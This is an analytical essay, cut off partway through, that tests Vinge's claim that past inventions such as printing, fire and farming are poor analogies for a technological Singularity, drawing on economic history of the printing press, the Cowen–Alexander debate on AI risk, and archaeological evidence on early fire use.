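# Is the printing press a guide to the Singularity? Historical and evolutionary comparisons for an intelligence explosion

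## Vinge's argument and the terms it uses

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical change in history that would follow if technology created minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. The idea in this form comes from Vernor Vinge (died 2024), a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He recalled in Blaschke's 2003 interview *Vernor Vinge* that he first used the word this way on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. He first used it in print in 1983, in the magazine *Omni*.

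In a 2009 interview with the transhumanist magazine *h+*, Vinge objected to comparing the Singularity to past inventions, as people who discuss it usually do. *Singularity school with Vernor Vinge*, a blog post on Futurismic, reproduces the passage. Vinge was responding to people who say that there have been singularities before and cite the printing press as an example. Vinge argued that anyone who knew what was coming could have explained a printing press and its consequences to a person living before Gutenberg, who might not have believed the consequences but would have understood them. Nobody could explain a printing press to a goldfish, and Vinge thought that humans who ask about the Singularity are roughly in the goldfish's position. Vinge therefore called fire, printing, cities and agriculture "not the right analogy" and proposed the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, or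 perhaps the rise of multicellular life.

If the Singularity is like the arrival of printing, people will live through it, argue about it and partly steer it, but if it is like the rise of humankind, they will be in the position that other animals were in when humans arose.

### The Singularity and the intelligence explosion

Vinge stated the idea most fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He wrote that the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would cause the change, and he saw four routes to such entities. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the change came before 2005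 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI (Vinge, 2010).

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the notes for another talk, gives a shorter definition, in which technology lets humans create, or become, "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Because of the word "every", a program that beats all humans only at chess, or only at proving theorems, does not qualify.

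In mathematics, a singularity is often a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, and Kelly (1995) introduced Vinge's idea to readers in those terms in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* magazine. Vinge (2005), in the notes for a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, explained that he meant a place where some regularity breaks down or where the rules profoundly change, and that nothing there has to become infinite. Some other arguments for a singularity do rest on growth curves that approach infinity at a finite date, but an objection to those curves does not by itself count against Vinge's argument.

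The word "singularity" also has an older use that doesn't involve superhuman minds. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann had spoken of ever faster technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman minds are the essence of the Singularity, and without them people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Vinge went further in a 2008 conversation published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), saying that if nobody makes or becomes anything smarter than a human, progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen either.

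The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He didn't spell out the repetition, but presumably each better machine would design a better one still, making the process a runaway rather than a single improvement. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the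 twentieth century.

A Singularity in Vinge's sense could happen without an intelligence explosion, for example if a superhuman mind existed but needed half a century to design a better one. Vinge expected the two together. He wrote that once greater than human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster, and he saw no reason why it would not include making still more intelligent entities at still shorter intervals. In the 1993 paper he calls "the superhumanity" the essence of the Singularity in one place and the "intellectual runaway" its essence in another, which partly excuses readers who confuse the two ideas.

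### Soft and hard takeoff

Neither definition specifies how long the passage through the Singularity would take. Vinge called it a soft takeoff if it lasts years and a hard takeoff if it lasts hours or days. In a soft takeoff, according to Vinge in 2005, people might dispute when the change began and ended. A hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and would come without obvious precursors. In notes he added to the 1993 essay in 2003, which appear in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (2013), he had given longer times, a few hundred hours for a hard takeoff and decades or perhaps more than a century for a soft one.

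Vinge cared about the distinction because it affects planning. He thought a soft takeoff would allow much more foresight and careful experiment, and he found many reasons to be hopeful about it. He likened a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, possibly beyond any rational planning. He told Orban that most of his friends who talked about the Singularity considered a hundred-hour passage very unlikely. He found it frightening but not so implausible, largely because Palaeolithic humans must have seemed to other animals unnaturally quick at changing the world around them. He added that he was not claiming it would happen that way.

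### The argument in premises

The passage from 2009 is a few sentences of talk. Written out, the argument in it has three premises:

1. Before a past invention such as the printing press, someone could have explained the invention and its consequences to the people then living, and they would have understood.
2. Nobody can explain the world after the Singularity to humans as they are now.
3. An event that nobody could explain beforehand to those it will affect differs in kind from an event that somebody could explain to them.

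The Singularity therefore differs in kind from printing, fire, farming and cities, and Vinge infers from this that they are the wrong events to compare it with.

Premise 1 is weaker than it may seem. Vinge claimed only that people in 1400 could have followed a true account of what printing would do, not that anyone foresaw printing or would have believed the account. This distinction is easy to miss. In *the dark singularity*, a blog post about the interview, tychoish restates the argument as the claim that people could conceive of the press before Gutenberg, then concedes in a parenthesis that its effects were unimaginable. In Vinge's version, somebody could have explained those effects to them too.

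Premise 2 is the claim that life after the Singularity is unknowable, which Vinge made in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, humans cannot understand that life at all. Vinge told Kelly in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity, and told Blaschke in 2003 that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable" to people before it. In 2007 he wrote that events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to humans as opera is to a flatworm. In the weak form, the period is harder to know than earlier futures were. Vinge committed himself only to this in 2005, when he called what lies beyond "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The 2009 argument seems to need the strong form, because premise 3 is about a difference in kind, and a Singularity that is merely harder to explain than printing was would differ from it only in degree.

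In 1993, Vinge distinguished between a mind that thinks faster than a human and one that thinks better, which partly explains why the world after the Singularity would be so hard to understand. The faster mind would be formidable, but still a human sort of mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would ever add up to one human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence deals only with faster minds.

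Vinge also limited his claim to the world after the Singularity, not the approach to it. Asked in 2010 whether people now knew more than before, he answered "no" for the world afterwards and "maybe" for the run-up. The claim may also not hold for anyone who is changed along the way. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, told Vinge in 1982 that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and would see quite clearly what was going on. Vinge, who retold the story to Orban, granted that unintelligibility may be moot if humans become smarter as they go. He still guessed at what might follow, and the 1993 paper ends with minds that exchange thoughts far faster than speech and that copy and merge pieces of themselves.

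The clearest support for premise 3 comes from 2010, when Vinge called the Singularity "qualitatively different" from the Industrial Revolution and the development of agriculture because, he said, the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us. People were still the top players after the two earlier changes.

All this only rules comparisons out. To support one, Vinge needed a past event that did share the feature, and he believed the rise of humans was such an event. He wrote in the same notes that it certainly had "the quality of unknowability" for the animals that came before humans.

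### How his preferred comparison moved

Vinge's preferred comparison changed somewhat between 1993 and 2010. In 1993 he wrote that the best analogy he saw was "with the evolutionary past", because humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. But the 1993 paper already compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, first in its opening and again when Vinge asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the Singularity. He replied that he had only analogies to point to, and named that one.

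Two years later, in the conversation with Kelly, Vinge called the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom "the closest analogy". In the same interview he said, more loosely, that technology was one with biology and with the rise of multicellular life forms. He was talking about technology over the long course of history, and did not yet offer multicellular life as a parallel to the Singularity.

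Vinge was more tentative in his 2005 notes. He listed other radical changes, nearly all with question marks: the printing press, agriculture and fire; the incomprehensibly rapid progress that Ulam's tribute describes; the rise of humankind; and the beginnings of all life on Earth. Beside the rise of humankind he wrote, "Perhaps this is the closest analogy". In a 2009 interview that Futurismic quotes, he gave multicellular life as an alternative to humankind, again with a "perhaps".

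In 2010, Vinge wrote that he used to think the rise of humankind was the best analogue, but that the Cambrian explosion, the comparatively sudden appearance of many complex forms of life about half a billion years ago, now seemed possibly more like what was happening. He still considered the rise of humankind the most recent analogue. His reasoning had also changed. His 2009 argument was based on what nobody could explain, whereas he now expected that most or all of the routes to superhuman intelligence might succeed, which would produce a great variety of minds.

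### What a past event could be a guide to

A past event can be a good comparison for a later one in some respects and useless in others. It might be a guide to how fast the change comes, how large it is, who gains and loses by it, or what anyone could know beforehand. The spread of the telephone, for example, may be decent evidence about how quickly households take up a new device, but no evidence about whose jobs the device will end.

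Vinge used animal comparisons for all four subjects: speed, size, gains and losses, and foreknowledge. He used them for speed when he defended the hard takeoff. For size, he wrote in 1993 of a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. In the same paper, he wrote about gains and losses that people could no more expect to keep an ultraintelligent machine as their tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee could expect to make use of people. He added that readers who wondered how bad things could get should think of how people treat animals. The goldfish and flatworm comparisons concern foreknowledge. The premises of the argument against the printing press also concern only foreknowledge, but its conclusion, that inventions are the wrong analogy, is not limited to foreknowledge.

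Vinge was choosing between what forecasters call the outside view and the inside view. Someone taking the outside view forecasts a new event from the record of a set of past events, called the reference class, while someone taking the inside view forecasts from the workings of the new event itself. A family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take can ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took (outside view) or add up the days for plumbing, tiling and cupboards (inside view).

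An outside view of the Singularity needs a reference class of past events, and Vinge disagrees with people who cite the printing press over which events belong in it. If the Singularity is grouped with inventions, the class is large, and humans remained the most intelligent creatures after every one of them. The class is very small if it consists of arrivals of new kinds of creature, and none of the creatures that were overtaken left a record. Good takes the inside view in his argument for an intelligence explosion. He reasons from what a machine that can design machines could do, without appealing to any past event.

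## The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Enough records survive for economists to measure some of printing's effects. Printing is also a fair test of Vinge's first premise, that people living before an invention could have understood an explanation of it and its consequences.

### Cheaper books and more of them

A scribe needed nearly a year to copy a Bible by hand, according to *Connect the Dots*, a chapter of a popular book on technology and ideas. As printing spread, the price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) reports in *Information Technology and Economic Change*. *Connect the Dots* reports that by 1500, 236 towns had presses, which had printed some 40,000 editions in perhaps 20 million copies, more books than Europeans had copied by hand in the previous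 thousand years. Those figures are on the high side. Dittmar counts 205 cities with presses, and the British Library catalogue he used lists 27,873 books.

In *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, Buringh and van Zanden (2009) estimated how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. For manuscripts, they started from a sample of known copies and corrected for its geographical and historical gaps. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by a cautious guess at the usual print run. They found that output grew by around one per cent a year on average, doubling about every 70 years. They think lower prices and higher literacy probably explain the rise after 1450. The two reinforced each other, because cheaper books made learning to read more worthwhile, and a larger trade brought economies of scale that lowered prices further.

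Whether printing broke the earlier trend depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* fits one exponential curve to these estimates for the years before 1500 and another for the years after. The doubling time of book output fell from 104 years to 43. The paper also looks for jumps, points at which output ran far ahead of its past trend. Output was 180 years ahead in 1500, but it had also been 161 years ahead in 900 and 134 years ahead in 1200, before Gutenberg, so printing was not the only thing that could produce a jump of similar size. The early data have only one point per century, and AI Impacts warns that jumps in such a series may mean nothing at the scale of a year.

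There is less evidence on prices. The English series contains only 32 quotations from before 1450. It shows a sharp fall after the press arrived, and perhaps an earlier one around 1350, when paper may have been replacing parchment in England. Anyone who measures the trend from before paper came into use can read the fall after Gutenberg as the continuation of an earlier decline.

The change of pace also happened only once, and the historical record does not strongly support the idea that printing drove its own improvement. *Connect the Dots* describes printing as "autocatalytic", a process that feeds itself, because cheap books can explain how to make more cheap books. That would make printing loosely similar to Good's intelligence explosion. But printers kept the method of casting metal type partly secret for almost a century, and the first known published description dates from 1540. Dittmar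 adds that printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800, and that book prices fell only modestly in that period.

### Cities with presses and cities without

Economists who looked for an effect of printing on national productivity or income per head found none. Dittmar looked at cities instead, because printing was an urban trade. He took a city's population growth as a sign of its prosperity, because there are no figures for income per head in individual cities at that time. Deaths outnumbered births in the towns of the period, so a town grew only if it attracted migrants, who came mainly for wages and opportunities.

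He first compared cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew about 20 percentage points more. The gap stayed nearly the same when he allowed for size, universities, ports, navigable rivers and political institutions. In the century before 1500, the same cities had grown no faster than the others.

Printers might still have picked towns that were about to prosper for reasons nobody can now measure, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz as what economists call an instrument. In the 1450s only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast type, and nearly all the printers who took the craft elsewhere were Germans, most of them trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press early, whatever its prospects. If distance from Mainz affected growth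 in no other way, the extra growth of nearby cities must be due to their presses.

The instrument passed several checks. Distance from Mainz did not predict how fast a city grew between 1400 and 1500, or whether it had a university. When Dittmar repeated the analysis using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead, he found no significant effect.

By this method, the advantage of having an early press rises to 78 percentage points. Dittmar concludes that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of the growth of European cities in the sixteenth century. The upper figure is shaky because its margin of error includes effects close to zero. Both figures also assume that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of cities without them. Most of the effect came from ports. In a smaller sample of cities with complete population records, 16 of the early printing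 cities were ports, and they grew far faster than other ports. The 67 that were not ports had a slight advantage that could be due to chance.

The evidence from ports suggests that printing helped by spreading commercial skills. Printers produced hundreds of commercial arithmetics and merchants' manuals, which taught readers to work out interest, profit shares and exchange rates. The first published description of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. These benefits stayed local because books were heavy and damp damaged them. One merchant family paid the equivalent of 30 days of a skilled craftsman's earnings to insure 21 books and carry them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain.

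Dittmar's results do not explain why so little of this appears in national income. The economist Gregory Clark argues that the book trade was so small that even a large fall in book prices had an "unmeasurably small" effect on the whole economy. Dittmar replies that this calculation leaves out what readers learned from the books. His data suggest two more reasons: only about one historic city in nine had a press by 1500, and where population grows to absorb any gain in output, a better technique leads to more townspeople rather than richer ones.

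War also cancelled some of the gain. From 1500 to 1800, the simple difference in growth between cities with and without presses shrinks to 7 percentage points, and in Germany and the Netherlands the cities with presses grew more slowly than the rest. Dittmar blames wars between Catholics and Protestants, which he connects to printing because print had helped to spread the Reformation. A statistician in 1650 with perfect national accounts might have concluded that the press had made no difference, but it is hard to imagine Good's intelligence explosion going unnoticed.

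### The Reformation and modern science

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing was a cause of both the Reformation and modern science. Scribes added new errors with each copy, whereas a printed edition gave readers in many places the same text, table or map, which they could compare and correct. She also thought the printer's workshop mattered because it brought scholars, merchants, craftsmen and mechanics together in a business for the first time.

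The claim about the Reformation has statistical support. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) also used distance from Mainz as an instrument, and found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to become Protestant. Since both studies use the same instrument, Dittmar's estimate for growth might include some effect of religion. Dittmar tested for this by controlling for each city's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther began his campaign, and the relationship between distance from Mainz and growth stayed the same.

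The claim about science is more disputed. In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns argued that printing alone did not make texts reliable. Printers pirated and altered one another's books. According to Johns, it took generations of work by printers, booksellers and learned societies to make print trustworthy.

Johns and Eisenstein agree that print mattered a great deal, but disagree about whether the press itself made texts reliable or people had to make them so. The record outside Europe gives Johns some support. Printers in China had movable characters by about 1000, according to *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of university lecture slides. *Connect the Dots* says that presses in China and Korea remained large and state-owned, perhaps because the scripts needed so many characters, and that rulers in Muslim lands banned Arabic presses until at least 1727.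 Nothing like the European upheaval followed in these places. The technology was similar, though not identical, and its effects depended heavily on who controlled it and what they allowed.

If Johns is right, much of the good that printing did depended on institutions that people built later, and they had a long time to build them. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, more than two centuries after Gutenberg started work. Even a soft takeoff in Vinge's sense might not give people that long to build new institutions.

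### What people foresaw, and what they could have understood

Some contemporaries saw that printing was important. In 1474 Werner Rolewinck called it "the art of arts, the science of sciences" and wrote that it had opened a treasure house of wisdom to the world. Dittmar quotes him in *Information technology and economic change*, a shorter account of the same research. Rolewinck was praising the wider circulation of works that only a few students could have consulted before, and the passage contains no hint of a split in the Church or a new way of doing science.

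Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim, was less enthusiastic. He wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 to urge monks to keep copying by hand, partly because parchment would outlast printed paper and partly because the work was good for them, though he then had the book printed. Both he and Rolewinck judged the press as a new way to produce the kinds of books they already knew.

The Church's actions are probably better evidence than either man's writings. According to Dittmar, the Church, princes and scribes did not resist printing. Rome was one of the cities that invited printers in. *Connect the Dots* notes that the one-page indulgence, a certificate sold to believers as a remedy for sin, was big business for early printers, and that the first effect of the press may have been to strengthen the clergy and nobility. A careful forecaster in 1470 could have concluded that printing was good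 for the papacy. In 1517 Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and printed pamphlets made him the first best-selling author. If the Church did not foresee this, it seems unlikely that anyone foresaw the scientific journal, which was much further off.

This doesn't count against Vinge, whose premise doesn't require foresight.

The premise is surely right about the device itself. In a story in *Connect the Dots*, a time traveller accidentally kills Gutenberg in 1448 and has to build the press himself. He asks sealcutters how to make metal letters, goldsmiths for a metal that expands as it cools, and linen weavers about their screw press. The copyists think the plan is crazy and the goldsmiths laugh at him, but they all understand what he wants, and most of them can supply some part of it. The story is fiction, but the crafts were real, and people who knew seals, ink and presses could have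 followed a description of a machine that combined them.

Some of the consequences would have taken longer to explain. Cheaper books would have needed no explanation, and the Reformation only a little, because people in 1440 already knew about heresies and the Church's violent suppression of them. The visitor would only have had to add that next time the heretics' writings would spread faster than anyone could burn them. The scientific journal would have taken several steps. The visitor might have started with letters between scholars, then described hundreds of people receiving the same letter every month, and then explained that strangers would check each other's claims. A patient listener could probably have followed all this, though he might not have understood why people would do it.

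A historian sent back to 1440 could recite the events after 1450 in order, but couldn't say with much confidence which of them printing caused. Eisenstein and Johns disagree about its effect on science, and Clark and Dittmar disagree about its effect on the economy. So the premise that someone could have explained the consequences is a bit too generous, if that means explaining what the press caused. This is a gap in the evidence, though, and has little to do with the listener's intelligence. A person in 1440 could have understood what Eisenstein and Johns disagree about, whereas Vinge's goldfish could not even have understood what a book is.

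### Printing as a reason to go ahead with AI

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) used the press to argue that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He wrote that no one at the beginning of printing, or of the fossil fuel era, had much idea of the changes to come. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, in which every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity. He admitted that printing did harm, citing the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He still thought that anyone replaying history would choose to have the press, and that "we should take the plunge" with AI.

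Cowen's claim about printing doesn't contradict Vinge's, because Cowen is talking only about prediction.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy of the title is to argue that because nobody has any idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three possible ones:

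- **Humanity has survived every invention so far.** Perhaps there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0 per cent. Alexander answered that there have been about a dozen cases of a more intelligent species succeeding an older one, and that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a base rate of about 100 per cent. He called this exchange "reference class tennis", a name he took from the forum LessWrong. His point was that Cowen had given no reason to prefer one class over the other.
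- **Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes.** Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Anyone can list dozens of harmless reasons for its visit, but making the list longer does not make the ship safer, because nothing guarantees that the items on it are equally likely.
- **Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous.** Alexander replied that a lack of proof does not make the probability zero. People in that position still have to make a best guess, and his own was a 33 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction.

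A LessWrong commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* argued that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic.

Alexander seems right that uncertainty doesn't imply safety. Also, if the effects of a radical technology are as unforeseeable as Cowen says, the fact that printing turned out well tells us very little about whether AI will. Cowen nevertheless forecast that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, and by 2025 he seemed readier to make forecasts. *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (Cowen and Balwit, 2025) appeared under a summary saying that AI would bring on a crisis about what it is to be a person.

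Whether printing was worth it also depends on who is judging. People in 2023 enjoyed the benefits and had not lived through the religious wars. Survivors of the Thirty Years War might have judged differently, since the population in parts of north-eastern Germany fell by as much as 30 per cent during the war.

Cowen also argued that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so holding back AI would not preserve a safe status quo. Alexander hardly addressed this argument, which is reasonable and doesn't depend on the printing press. But it only shows that both options are risky. To justify going ahead with AI, Cowen would need to show that doing so is less risky than holding back, or that its benefits make up for the extra risk, and radical agnosticism makes either hard to show.

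### Large models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) put large models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, in the same category as writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. They argue that it is a basic mistake to treat these models as intelligent agents or as early versions of them.

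Shalizi (2025), a co-author of Farrell's, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. Writing and printing qualify, and he thinks language models do too, as a new form of information retrieval. A social technology condenses what many people know into something simple enough to act on. A market price is an example, because buyers can use it without knowing how the goods were made. But what a price leaves out, such as pollution, can do harm. Farrell and colleagues think that large models combine the two kinds of technology. The models summarise an enormous body of human writing and let people rearrange it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

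If this is correct, historians of printing have a lot to offer, and none of it requires predicting how fast AI will advance. Farrell and colleagues expect the familiar troubles of new media to return, including misinformation and conflict between producers and distributors of information. They ask whether large models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. They also point out that editors, peer review and libel law developed to limit the damage print could do, and that establishing them took long effort. Johns made a similar point about trust in books.

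AI differs from printing in at least one respect that the four mention themselves. Around 2000, people converted nearly all existing text, pictures and film into digital form, which anyone can send instantly and copy without limit. Early printers had to travel from town to town and find a backer, because a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. The slow spread of printing is therefore poor evidence about how fast AI will spread, even if AI is the same kind of thing.

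In an August 2025 post excerpted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell wrote that the cultural view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side". This holds only for the systems that the view describes. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle learn about the world and set itself new goals, since human brains do. Vinge's argument is about superhuman minds, so he could have agreed that a chatbot is like a library and still denied that the Singularity is like one.

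The disagreement therefore comes down to whether large models can develop into agents. Farrell and colleagues say that "scaling" (using more data and computing power) will not turn them into agents. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, repeat that it is a category error to see them as "self-motivated agents in the making", and describe AI as a further stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". But being a cultural technology does not by itself stop something from being an agent, since a human teacher also condenses what other people have written and passes it on. The argument also requires that large models cannot do what agents do, such as revise their picture of the world in light of new evidence. The 2025 paper supports that claim partly with facts about the models of its time, for instance that even the newest usually began from a dialogue with a human user. Such facts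 can change within a few years, and printing could then stop being a good comparison even for large models.

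## Fire, farming and cities

Fire, farming and cities, the three older items on Vinge's list of wrong comparisons, all changed human life more than printing did. The evidence about them is thinner, because fire and farming began long before writing. Most of what survives is burnt bone, seeds, skeletons and DNA.

### From using fire to making it

Using fire is much easier than making it. Hawks and other birds gather at wildfires to catch the animals that flee. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, suggests that early hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the apes) began similarly, by searching burnt ground for eggs, lizards and rodents. They would then have had to learn to carry fire and keep it alight through a wet season or a winter. Making fire probably came last. Gowlett therefore treats the discovery of fire as a set of long processes rather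 than an event.

Some of the oldest evidence of fire use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) examines the bones of small mammals, mostly the prey of barn owls, from a layer between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. The team used infrared spectroscopy, which detects changes that strong heat makes in bone mineral, and a blue lamp, under which burnt bone glows red when viewed through a filter. Both methods identified all 32 white and grey bones from the layer as burnt. The bones lay about 30 metres inside the cave, too deep for a wildfire to reach, so the team concludes that hominins, most likely *Homo erectus*, brought the fire in, though it found no sign of cooking.

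Nick Ashton, a British Museum archaeologist who did not work on the study, called the evidence strong but noted the wide range of dates, as Mehra (2026) reports in *Ancient human ancestors may have first used fire 1.79 million years ago*. Other outside experts considered the traces indirect and wanted clearer signs, such as hearths or cooked food, according to Exame's *O fogo pode ter entrado na história humana muito antes do imaginado* (2026).

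Traces this old are rare. Archaeologists have hundreds of finds of hominin activity from between 2 and 1 million years ago, but Gowlett counts at most five with evidence of burning. Poor preservation explains part of this. *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)* (Stepka, Azuri and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of fire at a site in Israel where no sign of it was visible. But among more than half a million flints and bones from one cave in southern France, nothing burnt is older than 400,000 years, which is hard to explain by poor preservation alone. Traces of fire become much more common after that date.

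The oldest evidence of anyone making fire also dates from about 400,000 years ago. Ashton and his colleagues published it in *Nature* in December 2025, after years of digging at Barnham in Suffolk. The New York Times (2025) reported that they found a patch of soil that had burned repeatedly over decades beside an ancient watering hole, and no sign of a wildfire in the surrounding area. The fires reached more than 700°C, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* (2025). Two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck against flint, lay beside heat-shattered flints. The nearest known source of pyrite is some 40 miles away, so someone probably carried it there.

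Before Barnham, the oldest known evidence of fire-making was wear marks on Neanderthal hand axes from France, about 50,000 years old. *Use it or lose it* (2025) criticises the study of those axes for finding no pyrite on them and for not running its experiments blind. Pyrite has been found at Barnham. The fire-makers there were probably early Neanderthals, although this is inferred from a skull of similar age at Swanscombe. Davis notes in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England* that no human fossils have been found at Barnham itself.

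Archaeologists disagree about how far fire-making had spread. Michael Chazan, one of the Wonderwerk team, told The New York Times that the practice at Barnham looked local and that many Neanderthals had no access to suitable stones. Ashton expects that anyone who met people with the skill would have copied it. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* (2018) explains that pyrite crumbles in humid air, so the lack of other finds doesn't prove the skill was rare.

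On present evidence, at least 670,000 years separate the fires at Wonderwerk from the pyrite at Barnham. Future finds may shorten the interval, but this was still a very slow takeoff.

### Did cooking make humans?

In his cooking hypothesis, the anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that fire changed the bodies of those who used it. Cooking lets the small intestine digest more of a food before the rest passes to the large intestine, where microbes take some or all of the remaining energy. *Human adaptation to the control of fire* (Wrangham and Carmody, 2010) reviews experiments in which cooking raised the energy people got from starchy foods by 12 to 35 per cent, and from egg protein by 45 to 78 per cent. Cooked food is also softer, so it takes less work to digest.

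Humans now seem unable to do without the gains from cooking. A survey of 513 people in Germany who had long eaten mostly raw food found that about half the women on a wholly raw diet had stopped menstruating, even though they had blenders and a year-round supply of farmed food, which no forager had. Wrangham and Carmody know of no human population that has lived on raw wild food.

The human gut is only about 60 per cent of the size expected for a primate of our weight. Gut tissue uses a lot of energy, so once cooked food was reliably available, natural selection would have favoured individuals with smaller guts. The energy saved could have gone to the brain, which also needs a lot of it.

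Wrangham uses fossils to date the change, because early fires leave little evidence. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago, had smaller chewing teeth than any earlier hominin, and its barrel-shaped ribcage suggests a smaller gut. Its brain averaged 849 cubic centimetres, against 601 for the earlier *Homo habilis*. *Homo erectus* was also poorly built for climbing, and Wrangham and Carmody doubt it could have slept on the ground among lions and hyenas without a fire. They add that bodies can adapt quickly to a new diet. The ability to digest milk as an adult, for example, has evolved at least twice in the last 7,000 years among peoples who kept dairy animals.

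The main objection is that the evidence for fire comes too late. Even the oldest possible age for the Wonderwerk fires is about 100,000 years after *Homo erectus* appeared. Those fires also seem to have been occasional, whereas a body that depends on cooking needs fire nearly every day. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) plotted hominin brain volumes over time and found steady growth, with no change of pace that matched the evidence for fire. It also tested raw and cooked beef on mice and found no energy gain from cooking. It cites another team's comparison of 100 mammal species, which found no tendency for species with bigger brains to have smaller guts.

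There are also other ways to soften food. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (2025) points out that *Homo erectus* could have sliced and pounded its food with stone tools, and argues that early fires served mainly to preserve meat and keep scavengers off it. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* (2023) proposes fermented food instead. It also objects that keeping a fire takes planning, which would have been difficult for an animal with a brain barely larger than an ape's.

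Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, concedes that no explanation of when cooking began is yet satisfactory. If it began around 400,000 years ago, when traces of fire become more common, it is unclear how *Homo erectus* managed on raw food with such small teeth and weak jaws. The anatomical changes closer to that date also look too slight for a change in diet that large.

The claim that humans depend on cooked food seems secure, whenever cooking began, but the claim that cooking enlarged the brain is much less so. The first claim alone makes fire fit poorly in Vinge's list, because humans evolved to need fire, whereas printing did not change its users' bodies. If the second claim is also true, fire helped cause the rise of humankind, the event Vinge preferred as a comparison.

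It would also have involved a loop somewhat like Good's. Cleverer hominins would have been better at keeping fires, and the fires would have helped feed larger brains. But in Good's loop a machine designs its successor, whereas this one would have worked through natural selection, over perhaps a million years. The distant descendants who benefited would not have known that anything had changed.

### Farming

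Farming began independently in at least six parts of the world, including the Fertile Crescent of western Asia (from about 11,500 years ago), China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes. Farmers in the Americas cannot have copied the idea from Asia. People had lived without farming for well over a hundred thousand years, then several groups invented it within a few thousand years of one another. The usual explanation is that the climate became warmer and steadier after the last ice age. If so, one group's decision not to farm would have made little difference in the long run.

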